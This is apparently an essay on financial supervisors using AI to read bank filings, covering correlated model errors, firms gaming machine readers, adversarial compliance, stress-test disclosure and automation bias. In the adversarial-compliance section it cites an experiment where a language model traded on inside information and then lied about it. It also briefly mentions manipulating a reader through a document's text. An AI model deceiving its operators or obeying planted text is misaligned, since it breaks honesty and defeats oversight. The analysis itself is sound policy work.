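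The cause of correlated errors doesn't matter to a supervisor that wants to know how many faulty filings get through. Difficulty alone can raise that number substantially. Suppose 20% of filings are hard, and a bank's tool errs on 17% of those and 2% of the rest, while an unrelated reader errs on 34% and 4%. The overall error rates are still 5% and 10%, but the reader now passes 122 faulty filings per 10,000, instead of the 50 expected if errors were independent. This amounts to an *r* of 0.11, even though the two systems share nothing except a higher error rate on the same filings.

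The right response to correlated errors depends on their cause. Using another vendor's model to read the filings may fix a weakness that comes from a particular model, but it won't make a hard plan any easier to judge.

### What the supervisor has that the bank's machine lacks

The experiments mostly gave every model the same question and the same information, which makes overlap more likely. A supervisor's reader does a different task from the bank's drafting tool. It can use different data and instructions, and it can compare banks. Each of these differences should lower *r*, but for different kinds of fault.

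Checking filings against other data probably helps the most. Danielsson notes that authorities hold data nobody else has, and Danielsson and Uthemann add that authorities can demand almost any record from a bank after the fact. Suppose that in the example with *r* = 0.3, such data give the reader an independent way to check 60% of the faults, and that it misses 10% of those and 49% of the rest. About 128 faulty filings would then pass instead of 246, and if the reader's overall accuracy stayed at 90%, *r* would fall to about 0.12. The 60% is an illustration, and the true share depends on the filing. Data can show that a loan balance is wrong, but not whether anyone would buy a subsidiary in a panic. They also don't help if they come from the same faulty ledger as the filing.

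Authorities can't always combine their data. Danielsson and Uthemann describe barriers to sharing it between countries, between authorities in one country, and even between departments of a single central bank. As a result, nobody in 2008 had an overview of the market for structured credit, the repackaged loans at the centre of that year's financial crisis.

Different instructions can make a large difference when the model has the relevant information but was not prompted to use it. If a bank asks a model to make the case for selling its insurance arm, the model may not mention that a foreign regulator must approve the sale. The same model may well mention this if a supervisor asks for reasons the sale could fail. *r* could fall close to zero for such errors. But if the model has no information about a recent change in the foreign country's law, no instruction will make it raise the problem,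 and *r* will not change.

The limited evidence suggests that small changes in instructions have little effect on correlated errors. After further work on the students' programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in working conditions would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that manage investments and review one another's work, says the agents' different objectives give only partial protection when all of them run on one model. It describes mixing models, and adding ordinary calculations that don't depend on a language model, as stronger protection. In the prediction-market experiments, instructions did change the correlation drastically, to −0.33, but only between honest agents and agents ordered to bet against the truth, which is not much use to a supervisor.

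Comparing firms is a good way to catch a mistake that only one bank makes. If nine banks expect to lose 8% on an emergency sale of bonds and the tenth expects to lose 2%, the tenth is easy to find with a spreadsheet. If all ten banks got the 2% from the same model, none stands out, and their agreement makes the figure look well supported. Comparisons could therefore bring *r* close to zero for individual mistakes but leave it unchanged for common ones, which are the kind a monoculture produces.

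In that case, adding up the planned sales is more useful than comparing them, because the total can still show that the market couldn't absorb them all. The sum is simple arithmetic, so a language model's blind spot doesn't affect it, but someone still has to think of adding up those particular sales.

### The missing measurement

No one appears to have measured *r* for real filings. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) estimate a correlation of about 0.60 between the trading signals of investors that use AI. Their data come from SEC filings that list what each investor owns, but the estimate does not measure errors in those filings.

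An authority could get a rough estimate of *r* by experiment. It could ask several models to draft recovery plans from the same bank's data, have experts find the faults in each draft, and then run its own AI reader on all of them. If the reader missed 10% of the faults in other models' drafts but 30% in drafts from the model it runs on, the difference would show how much sharing a model raises the miss rate. With the error rates used above, a miss rate of 30% would mean an *r* of about 0.15.

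The experts would have to work without the reader's help, and they would probably still miss many of the faults it misses. The experiment would therefore underestimate *r*, so a low result would be less reassuring than it looked, though a high one would be a good reason to worry.

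## Gaming: filings adjusted to satisfy a machine reader

Two machines can fail on the same filing by accident, but the argument's third premise is about intent. A firm that knows a machine will read its filing can keep adjusting the filing until it passes.

A change to a filing or the business is a real improvement, rather than gaming, if it makes either one sounder. A written disclosure becomes sounder when it gives readers a truer picture of the firm. For example, a company's risk section might state only that losing a major customer could harm its results. Before filing, staff run the section through their own AI tool, which flags the sentence as vague, and they rewrite it until the flag disappears. The table shows four possible outcomes.

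| New wording | The facts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Our two largest customers provide 31% of sales, and one contract ends in March | All true | Real improvement |
| The loss of one or more significant customers could materially reduce revenue, margins and cash flow across several segments | True, but no more informative than before | Gaming |
| Our two largest customers provide 31% of sales | The share is 41%, but staff used an old spreadsheet | Honest error |
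| No major customer has told us that it plans to leave | One has, and the finance chief knows | Fraud |

All four versions could satisfy the tool, because it checks only the text. The staff who wrote the second version used longer, more technical wording to clear a flag before a deadline, and may not have wanted to hide anything. Intention to deceive is therefore a poor test for gaming. A better test is whether reading the new version would help someone forecast the company's sales more accurately.

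The D&O Diary (2025), a blog about the legal liability of directors and officers, advises boards to check that a company's statements are true when it uses AI to improve how its reports score under AI analysis. This is good advice against error and fraud, but it would not catch a report that was reworded to score better and contains only true statements.

### Why measures wear out

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem, now known as Goodhart's law, in 1974. In the version that Danielsson and Uthemann quote, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

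Suppose that in past recovery plans, the banks that named a likely buyer for each subsidiary were the ones that had really prepared a sale. A supervisor notices this and sets its machine reader to give higher scores to plans that name buyers. Before long every plan names them, including those of banks that never contacted one, and the supervisor can learn almost nothing from the names about whether a bank has prepared a sale. The reader would still perform well in a test on the old plans.

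Strategic classification is the formal study of how people change their features to get a better score. It models the review of filings as a game in which the supervisor first chooses a rule for passing them, and firms then change whatever the rule measures if passing is worth more to them than the change costs.

Suppose a reader scores plans from 0 to 100, and a plan is sound if it would score at least 60 without polishing. Passing is worth €100,000 to a bank, and each point gained by polishing costs €10,000, so a bank will pay for up to 10 points. With a pass mark of 60, every plan with an unpolished score of 50 or more will therefore pass. A supervisor that expects this can raise the pass mark to 70. It is then no longer worth polishing a plan with an unpolished score below 60, but banks with sound plans between 60 and 70 have to pay for polishing to pass.

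Cheap AI drafting undermines this solution. The pass mark has to be 60 plus the number of points a bank can afford, which is €100,000 divided by the price of a point. If a point costs less than €2,500, the pass mark would have to be higher than 100, the top of the scale, so no pass mark can separate sound plans from faulty ones.

Polishing a plan to raise its score may also cost large banks less than small ones. Suppose a large bank pays €5,000 a point and a small one pays €10,000, each will spend up to €100,000, and a sound plan is one that would score at least 60 unpolished. With a pass mark of 70, large banks' unsound plans can pass if their unpolished scores are between 50 and 60. Raising the mark to 80 stops this, but it also fails small banks' sound plans with unpolished scores between 60 and 70.

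A bank can also raise its score by making its plan sounder. If one point costs €8,000 through real improvement and €10,000 through polish, the bank will improve its plan, as the supervisor wanted. If AI cuts the cost of polish to €1,000 a point, the bank will polish instead. AI may also make real improvement cheaper, for example by finding a missing legal approval, so the result depends on which cost falls faster. A supervisor can influence the bank's choice by checking things that are expensive to fake, such as a rehearsal of the sale or a letter from the buyer.

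### Twenty attempts at one check

A bank that can test drafts on a copy of the supervisor's machine reader can find a faulty filing that passes without knowing the supervisor's rule. If the reader passes 10% of faulty drafts and the bank tests 20 independent faulty drafts on an exact copy, it has about an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes.

But drafts of one plan usually describe the same doubtful sale, so a reader that detects the fault in one draft will probably detect it in the next. This matters more when the reader's decision depends on the underlying fault than when it depends on the wording. In each row of the table, the reader passes 10% of faulty plans at the first attempt.

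| Assumption about faulty plans | 1 draft | 5 drafts | 20 drafts | 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft has an independent 10% chance | 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| Half never pass; in the other half, each draft has a 20% chance | 10% | 34% | 49% | 50% |
| One in ten always passes and the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A supervisor can test which row is most accurate by having a language model rewrite known faulty plans many times without correcting the faults, then running its machine reader on every version. If the verdicts keep changing, the reader is responding to style, and banks will be able to exploit it. This experiment needs few resources and would be more informative than measuring the reader's accuracy on old filings.

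The bank's practice tool will rarely be an exact copy of the supervisor's reader either. Suppose each tool passes 10% of faulty drafts. If their errors are unrelated, a faulty draft that passes the practice tool still has only a 10% chance of passing the supervisor's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that chance rises to 37%, and a bank that tests up to 20 independent drafts has about a 33% chance of getting a faulty plan through. Even a rather poor copy would therefore more than triple the bank's chance of success. A supervisor that uses the same commercial model as the banks gives them a better practice tool, even if it keeps its instructions secret.

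A bank can game a machine reader without anyone being dishonest. Staff who sincerely believe in their plan may run it through a compliance tool and fix whatever the tool flags, as a careful firm should. If they change only the wording, the new draft will hide the fault as effectively as one written to deceive.

### Evidence that firms adapt

The best evidence on text comes from US company filings. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied how companies changed their reports as investors began using machines to read them. They couldn't observe the reading, so they counted downloads by computers that fetched filings in batches from the SEC's public database. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary of an earlier version, reports that machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in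 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, and that their share of all downloads doubled from 39% to 78%.

Companies that expected more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process, for example by formatting tables so that a program could recognise them. An increase of one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Downloads by people had no meaningful relationship with machine readability, according to the researchers' article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A table that software can read is better for everyone, including the supervisor, so this kind of formatting isn't gaming.

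Cao and colleagues' finding on word choice is more worrying. Researchers had long measured the tone of company reports by counting negative words from the Harvard dictionary, a general-purpose list. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for finance, which became a standard input for algorithms that read filings. After 2011, companies with many machine readers used fewer of the negative words on the finance list, but did not cut back on those in the Harvard dictionary. If their business had simply been going better, they should have used fewer negative words from both lists.

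The effect is small. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of machine downloads was associated with a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the share of negative words, or 50 words in a report of 50,000. But companies only had to choose different words, and doing so would also have affected the SEC's early tool for investment advisers, which counted negative financial terms too. Companies also became warier of words that the new lists classed as uncertain or related to lawsuits. Managers of companies with more machine readers spoke in a more positive and excited tone on earnings calls between 2010 and 2016, according to voice-analysis software.

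Companies seem to adjust their tone for language models as well as for cruder tools that count words. The published study's second test, based on the 2018 release of the language model BERT, also supports the view that machine readers caused the change in tone. The effect was stronger at companies with more to gain from a good impression, such as those that needed outside financing. However, these companies were writing for investors, and making a false statement to a supervisor carries different risks.

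Banks' own risk models provide evidence from supervision itself, where much more money is at stake. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses German loan records to study the Basel II reform, which took effect in Germany in 2007. The reform let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank had to hold less capital, the shareholder funding that absorbs losses, against the loan. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it, and they often waited for more data before approving it.

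Because the approvals came one portfolio at a time, Behn and colleagues could compare large banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default within a year. At one bank, the company's loan might be in a portfolio that had already moved to the new system, so a low estimate saved capital. At another, the portfolio might still be waiting for approval, so the estimate didn't affect capital. The estimates were 22–29% lower where they saved capital, which at a typical level of risk reduced the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

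The estimates were also too low in absolute terms. Replacing the banks' estimates with actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Banks underestimated default risk most where they benefited most from doing so. Honest error is possible, since default is hard to predict and the period included a severe recession, but it shouldn't produce this pattern. Banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates than other banks for the same company in the same year. The estimates were also furthest below actual default rates for the safest-looking borrowers, where a small reduction saves the most capital. Meanwhile, banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new system, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky.

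The default estimate for an existing loan hardly changed when the loan moved to the new system, so banks weren't marking down old estimates, which a supervisor might have noticed. But in 2009, estimates for loans made in the 12 months after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the 12 months before it. The banks' models became less accurate once capital depended on them, a pattern that Behn and colleagues compare to Goodhart's law. A machine reader checking these banks' filings for false statements would have found very little.

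The study's data end in 2012, and the models were ordinary statistical ones. It therefore shows that banks game a check when they benefit from doing so, but it doesn't show that AI makes them do it more. The study also includes the caveat that other interpretations are possible.

Newer research gives some reason for optimism. *More Than Human* used language models to detect AI-written passages in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. The AI-written language was more positive and more sophisticated, but it didn't appear to help managers mislead investors, and managers with stronger reasons to mislead relied on AI less. Perhaps managers with something to hide prefer to write the words themselves. However, the study measures who used AI to write, while gaming depends on whether a company tests its text against an AI reader. A filing written entirely by a person could still be gamed this way.

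Everything-PR's *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026) advises companies writing for AI readers to describe risks specifically and use consistent names, which would improve most filings. Drafting so that AI readers miss bad news, a practice Bloomberg Government reported, is plainly gaming. There seems to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 of how firms adapt to a supervisor's machine reader, and a good one is hardly possible yet because so few authorities have fully deployed such tools.

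Someone may also try to manipulate a machine reader through the text of a document, so supervisors should test the reader for this weakness before relying on it.

### Adversarial compliance

A firm can also game the rules by changing its business and then describing it truthfully. Danielsson calls this adversarial compliance: AI finds lawful ways to meet a measured requirement while the underlying risk stays the same or grows. He argues that the rules for individual banks are an unusually good target for AI because they are known and change slowly. An AI system could find a way to take on debt that doesn't count as debt under the rules, or adjust a portfolio to do well in a stress test without making it less risky.

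The liquidity coverage ratio, which Danielsson and Uthemann discuss in a Systemic Risk Centre article, shows how this might work. It requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the money that would flow out over 30 days of stress. A €1 billion debt due in 25 days counts towards that outflow, but the same debt due in 35 days doesn't. A bank that always renews the loan before it has 30 days left to run can report a healthy ratio indefinitely, although in a panic it would have to find the €1 billion just a few days after the 30-day period ends.

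Any competent treasurer knows this trick, and so do supervisors. AI might let banks search thousands of contracts, across many legal entities and several sets of rules at once, for combinations that no treasurer would think of. It would also make the search cheap enough for a medium-sized bank. Danielsson adds that if banks use similar AI, they may find similar loopholes, so the hidden risks would build up in the same places and surface in the same crisis.

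A machine reader that checked every statement against perfect data would still miss this problem, because the filing is accurate. To notice the danger, the supervisor would have to ask what the rule was for and whether the bank would survive day 35.

A bank may game its filings without choosing to. If managers tell an AI system to minimise the cost of funding while meeting every regulatory ratio, adversarial compliance is a good solution to that problem. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, support this concern with an experiment by other researchers, in which a language model told to obey securities law and maximise profits traded on inside information and then lied about it. That trading was illegal, so the experiment is evidence that AI can pursue a goal in ways its owner didn't intend, but not that it will game rules lawfully. Danielsson and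 Uthemann don't measure how often banks use AI to find loopholes. They argue from banks' incentives and long history of finding loopholes by hand, which gives fairly strong reason to expect the practice but little indication of its scale.

Supervisors could also search for loopholes by giving an AI system a draft rule and a typical bank's balance sheet and asking for the cheapest way to comply. They could then close the worst loopholes before the rule takes effect. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest going further and connecting the authority's AI directly to the banks' systems, partly to test how they would respond to a rule. However, a bank could still exploit any serious loophole the supervisor missed.

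### Should the supervisor hide the test?

Keeping the criteria secret is the obvious defence against gaming, but it makes it harder for firms to verify their assessments. In its annual stress test, the US Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The result helps determine the bank's stress capital buffer, the capital it must hold on top of the minimum. For years the Fed didn't publish the full models, so a bank could see its result but couldn't fully check how the Fed had reached it.

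In December 2024, the Fed announced it would change the stress test, and several business groups sued it. They argued that the test's secrecy broke the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how US agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. The Fed proposed new rules in October 2025. According to a Federal Reserve (2025) staff memo, the published documents would generally include each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations. The board adopted the reforms by 6 votes to 1 on 30 September 2026, as reported by Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

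The dissenter was Michael Barr, who previously led supervision at the Fed. In September 2025 he had compared full disclosure of the models to handing out a test in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Barr predicted that the results would be too optimistic because banks would game the models and the Fed would make less conservative modelling choices.

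A bank could game a Fed model that predicts mortgage losses from the size of the loan relative to the value of the house but leaves out the borrower's job security. Suppose the model predicts a 4% loss on a class of mortgages, but in a real recession the loss would be 2% for borrowers with secure jobs and 6% for those with insecure jobs, who pay more interest. A bank with €10 billion of these mortgages could move from the safer borrowers to the riskier ones. Its predicted loss would stay at €400 million while its true loss rose from €200 million to €600 million. A bank that doesn't know the model can't be sure the Fed won't notice, but one that has the equations can use software to test millions of portfolios against them.

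Publication also lets outsiders point out that the model leaves out job security, so that the Fed could fix it. This is the best argument for disclosure, and the banks' associations make a similar one when they say that public input makes the test more accurate. But banks have the most detailed knowledge and a reason to report only some of the errors. Suppose the true loss rate is 4% in each of ten equal loan categories, and the Fed's model predicts 5% in five of them and 3% in the rest, so the average is right. Banks will complain about the five estimates that are too high and keep quiet about the others. If the Fed corrects every error they report, the average prediction falls to 3.5%, which makes the test as a whole too lenient even though each correction was justified. Academics and other critics can report the remaining errors, but they have less data and less money at stake.

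Secrecy hurts banks too. A bank can't show that a model contains a mistake if it can't see the model, and a buffer that jumps from year to year makes lending harder to plan. Bao's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the Fed expects the final rules to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the overall level. Much of the effect should come from averaging each bank's last two results, starting in 2028. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted by Banking Dive, objected that certainty is the opposite of what a stress test should provide. She has a point about the scenario, since real crises come without notice, but banks are still entitled to know how the Fed calculates their losses.

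Results so far don't settle the dispute. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that the large banks' total capital fell in the June 2026 test by the smallest amount since the Fed reformed the test in 2020. This isn't evidence of gaming, because the Fed had proposed changes to its models for that year and kept the buffers unchanged regardless of the result. Barr's other prediction, that public comment would make the test slow to change, has more support. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that freezing the buffers kept them at outdated levels when the Fed could have used the new results.

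A bank has a strong claim to see how the stress test works because the test feeds directly into a capital requirement. Secrecy is much easier to defend for a machine reader of filings that only helps staff choose which plans to read closely, since a bank that it wrongly flags loses some time answering questions. If the authority starts to reject plans based on the reader's output, the bank needs reasons that it can dispute. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that an AI system may not be able to explain its decision in terms that the firm or a judge can understand. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what a sound plan must contain, keep the reader's exact questions private, and have a supervisor give the bank specific reasons for any adverse decision.

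Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because banks file every year and see which plans draw questions. A large group with many subsidiaries learns faster than a small bank. Supervisors can slow this learning by changing the test. Under the Fed's final rules, for example, banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. A portfolio arranged to survive one shock may do badly in the other.

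A supervisor could make gaming harder by using several machine readers. Suppose a bank has tuned a faulty plan until it is certain to pass one reader, and each of four other readers would pass it 10% of the time. If the supervisor picks one of the five at random, the plan's chance of passing falls to 28%. If the supervisor runs all five and the others' errors are independent, the chance that none of them flags it is only 0.01%. But if each reader also independently flags 10% of sound plans, 41% of sound plans will get at least one flag for staff to review. Correlated errors would reduce both the protection and the extra work. Having people read a random selection of filings would also help, because a bank can't repeatedly test its plan on them beforehand.

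Changing the test also makes supervision less fair. A bank whose plan passed last year and fails this year, with no change in the bank or the rules, will reasonably ask which verdict was right. The supervisor can reduce this unfairness by varying how it looks for faults while keeping its definition of a fault the same.

Penalties work best against fraud. If a false statement saves a bank €1 million and the supervisor has a 5% chance of discovering it, a fine has to exceed €20 million to make lying unprofitable on average. Fines can still work when banks use algorithms, because the people who decide what an algorithm should optimise care about fines and their careers. Supervisors could also require banks to keep the drafts they tested with AI tools and the result for each. Twenty versions that state the same facts in different words would be good evidence of gaming, and honest banks would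 have little trouble producing their records.

Lawful gaming is harder to punish because the bank has followed the rules. A regulator could add a general duty not to defeat a rule's purpose, but banks would then have to guess what the supervisor will later decide the purpose was. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, see advantages in simpler requirements such as a leverage ratio, which sets a minimum amount of capital relative to a bank's total assets, regardless of their risk. Under a leverage ratio, a bank has almost no estimates to adjust in its favor. But the ratio also encourages banks to hold riskier assets, which earn more and need no more capital, so it probably works best as a floor beneath the risk-based requirements. To game both, a bank has to find a portfolio that its models rate as safe and that looks small on its balance sheet, which is possible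 but considerably harder than gaming either one.

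## Human reviewers: what they catch and who is responsible

The argument's fourth premise is that human reviewers don't catch the faults that the machines have missed. This matters because authorities often answer worries about machine readers by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

### Which filings a person sees

A supervisor who "reviews the AI's work" may read every filing or only the ones the AI flags. A senior official may also approve a whole batch of results after reading a summary. Reviewers are much more likely to find a fault in some of these jobs than in others.

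In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 filings are faulty, and the machine reader's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with those of the banks' drafting tools. The machine flags 1,008 filings, of which 254 are faulty, and passes the other 246 faulty ones. Suppose a person notices the fault in a filing 80% of the time when she reads it closely, but only 30% of the time when she relaxes because she knows the machine has passed it.

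| Who reviews | Filings read | Faulty filings found | Faulty filings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the supervisor accepts every flag | 0 | 254 | 246 |
| A person who reads only flagged filings | 1,008 | 203 | 297 |
| A person who reads everything and relaxes when the machine passes a filing | 10,000 | 277 | 223 |
| A person who reads everything without seeing the machine's verdicts | 10,000 | 400 | 100 |

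A reviewer who reads only flagged filings can't find any of the 246 faulty filings that the machine passed, however skilled she is. She can only dismiss flags. Dismissing them spares firms from pointless questions about 754 sound filings, but she also wrongly dismisses about 51 of the correct flags, which raises the miss rate from 49% to 59%.

An official who signs the results may not open any filings, but signing still gives her a reason to ask how staff reached their conclusions. Several signatures can be less effective than one if each reviewer relies on the others. If three people check a filing independently and each catches 70% of faults, only 2.7% get through. If each assumes that the others have been careful and catches only 30%, about 34% get through, which is more than the 30% one careful person would miss.

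The fourth premise is therefore true by definition for filings that nobody opens. For the rest, whether it is true depends on how reviewers behave when a machine has already assessed the filing.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes two forms of it in aviation and monitoring jobs that used older kinds of automation. People acted on wrong advice, and they overlooked problems the system failed to flag. Overlooking problems matters more when people review filings, because a faulty filing that the AI system passes reaches the human reviewer without a warning.

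Some of the best recent evidence on professionals comes from schools. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grader. A list marked each of the five answers right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient.

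When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points away from the fair grade if they thought it came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away if it was labelled as AI. The researchers' regression estimate of the label's effect is somewhat larger, at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

This result is fairly encouraging, because a lenient grade corresponds to a machine reader that passes a faulty filing. But the teachers had a list of the wrong answers, and a supervisor whose machine reader passes a recovery plan has no such list. The teachers also rated the AI grader well below the human colleague, yet let more of its harsh grade stand, which is worrying because it suggests that supervisors who say they distrust a tool may follow it anyway.

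Auditors' work is closer to a supervisor's. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which auditors worked with data that contained a warning sign of fraud. Of those who had built the data test themselves, 54% said more work was needed, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. These tests needn't involve AI, but most supervisors will also use a machine reader that someone else built, either a vendor or a central team at the authority.

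Automation bias does not appear in every experiment. In one, people judged a teacher's performance using a prediction that contradicted the other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. A repeat of the experiment had the same result, but participants also tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. Supervisors might similarly accept an algorithm's assessment of a bank more readily when it fits the bank's reputation.

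Some groups resist wrong AI advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task in which an AI system sometimes gave wrong advice. In the easy cases, the West Point group had about 61% lower odds of following the wrong advice. Training may explain this, or the academy may attract people who are less inclined to defer to a machine.

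People can also trust a machine too little. A supervisor who does so may ignore real faults that the machine has flagged. In a randomised experiment in Los Angeles, caseworkers who help people claim benefits answered 49% of difficult questions correctly on their own. Suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time raised this by 27 percentage points, to about 76%, but copying every suggestion would have added about 20 points more. Auditors can also be reluctant to use AI-supported advice. Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, describes two experiments on whether auditors weigh such advice more objectively after writing about their own professional strengths.

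People are also unreliable when they work without AI. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites estimates that 44% of refusals of US food stamps are incorrect and that 20% to 40% of decisions in a federal workers' compensation system contain errors. Financial supervisors handle fewer cases and have more time for each, so they probably do better, but that doesn't mean their error rate is close to zero.

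Fairly simple measures seem to reduce automation bias. According to Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, auditors' judgment could suffer when they thought a tool was sophisticated, but the effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that the auditors were missing signs of misstatements. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned that the AI could be wrong later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others.

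In the same research, participants who accepted the AI's biased advice more freely, and so made more mistakes, tended to rate the AI as more helpful (a correlation of 0.43). Asking staff whether they like a machine reader may therefore be a poor way for authorities to evaluate it, since the supervisors who are happiest with it may be the ones who check it least.

The premise is therefore too strong for filings that people do open. Reviewers catch some of what the machine misses, and they catch more if they know that it makes mistakes and that their managers care about finding those mistakes. None of these experiments measured how many faults supervisors find in real filings.

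### From advice to decision

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that an AI tool that only gives advice will end up making the decisions. People first come to trust AI because it does well on simple, safe tasks. Managers then give it harder tasks, partly because it costs less than staff. After seeing it be right many times, reviewers come to accept its suggestions. Eventually the authority understands the problem mainly through the AI's analysis, which may present a choice between one sensible option and one disastrous one. The authority then has no real basis for refusing the advice, and it may consider it too risky to switch the system off.

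Trust doesn't always grow in this way, and many people stop using a tool that doesn't fit into their working day. Prenio found that getting supervisors to accept generative AI was one of the main difficulties authorities faced. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot that improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40% in a randomised trial, but usage tended to decline during a 14-week pilot.

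But supervisors who keep using a machine reader will probably come to trust it too much, because most filings are sound. In the example above, 97.3% of the filings that the reader passes are sound. If a supervisor rereads 25 of them, she has a 50% chance of finding nothing wrong even if she notices every fault, although the reader misses about half of all faulty filings. She could easily conclude that the tool works and stop checking.

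AI may spread to harder tasks without a decision by managers. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's research service, drew on 31 interviews in eight public administrations and found that civil servants often experiment with commercial AI tools outside official channels. If supervisors do this too, an authority may believe it uses AI only for translation while its staff ask a chatbot whether a recovery plan is credible.

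In Prenio's survey, most authorities with tools in use let supervisors decide whether to use them. This is weak evidence against Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction, because optional tools can still be influential. Optional use could even hide a shift from treating a tool's output as advice to treating it as the decision, since the authority may have no record of how heavily supervisors relied on the tool. An authority that made a tool compulsory would have more reason to set rules for checking it.

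The last step, in which the authority can no longer refuse the advice, is most convincing in a financial crisis, when officials have hours to act and little experience to guide them. It is much less convincing for filings, because a supervisor has six months to review a recovery plan and can telephone the bank with questions. If the authority had to switch off its AI reader, it would review fewer plans closely for a while, which would be bad but not disastrous. Dependence on AI for reviewing filings should therefore remain reversible as long as enough staff can still do the work.

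### Loss of skill

A medical study gives reason to worry about whether human reviewers can catch errors. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that doctors who had used AI to help them find abnormalities during colonoscopies detected them at a lower rate when they no longer had the tool. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and speculated that overreliance on AI was partly to blame.

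Those doctors had learned to work without AI. At a supervisory authority, the bigger problem may be new staff who never learn to. If 15% of the people who review recovery plans leave each year, and their replacements use the machine reader from their first day, then after five years 44% of the team will have reviewed plans without it, and after ten years only 20%. The team's results may not show this change while the reader is working well.

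Seethamraju and Hecimovic studied how audit firms are already dealing with deskilling, complacency and the "illusion of competence", in which people mistake an AI tool's ability for their own. The firms said they were prepared, for example by controlling how they introduce AI tools and giving early-career auditors extra training. These measures sound sensible, but a firm is not the best judge of whether its own staff overestimate their ability.

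In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 60% of traditional financial institutions named "loss of human oversight and collective forgetting" as a top risk of AI, compared with 42% of regulators. Collective forgetting means an organisation loses the knowledge it would need to do the work by hand in a crisis. The institutions may worry more because they use more AI and have seen this begin to happen.

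The difference doesn't necessarily mean that regulators are complacent. The survey covered AI in finance generally, and regulators chose other worries more often, such as cyber and operational resilience (59%). Half of them also named a closely related concern, gaps in governance and control, compared with a third of firms. Still, an authority that worries about firms' governance could overlook its own loss of skill. It can guard against this by having every reviewer assess a few plans each year without the tool.

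### Who answers for a wrong filing

A firm remains responsible for its filing whether a person or a language model wrote it. In the US, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no false statement of an important fact and no misleading omission. They must also take responsibility for the company's disclosure controls and report how effective they are. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can go to prison.

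The statement about controls makes "to their knowledge" a much weaker defence for an executive who did not know that a model had invented something. If a company lets a model draft its report and has no reliable way of checking the text, its executives will struggle to justify calling its controls effective.

UK financial regulation also makes named senior managers personally responsible for parts of a firm's business. Reed and colleagues point out that this assumes people can foresee and control the risks, and that autonomous AI undermines both assumptions. This problem arises when an agent prepares and submits a filing by itself in ways nobody expected. But a firm that uses AI only for drafting can't credibly claim that it couldn't foresee errors, because it is well known that language models sometimes invent facts. Reed and colleagues say that when AI only advises, the firm must use training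 and procedures to stop staff from approving its output without checking it.

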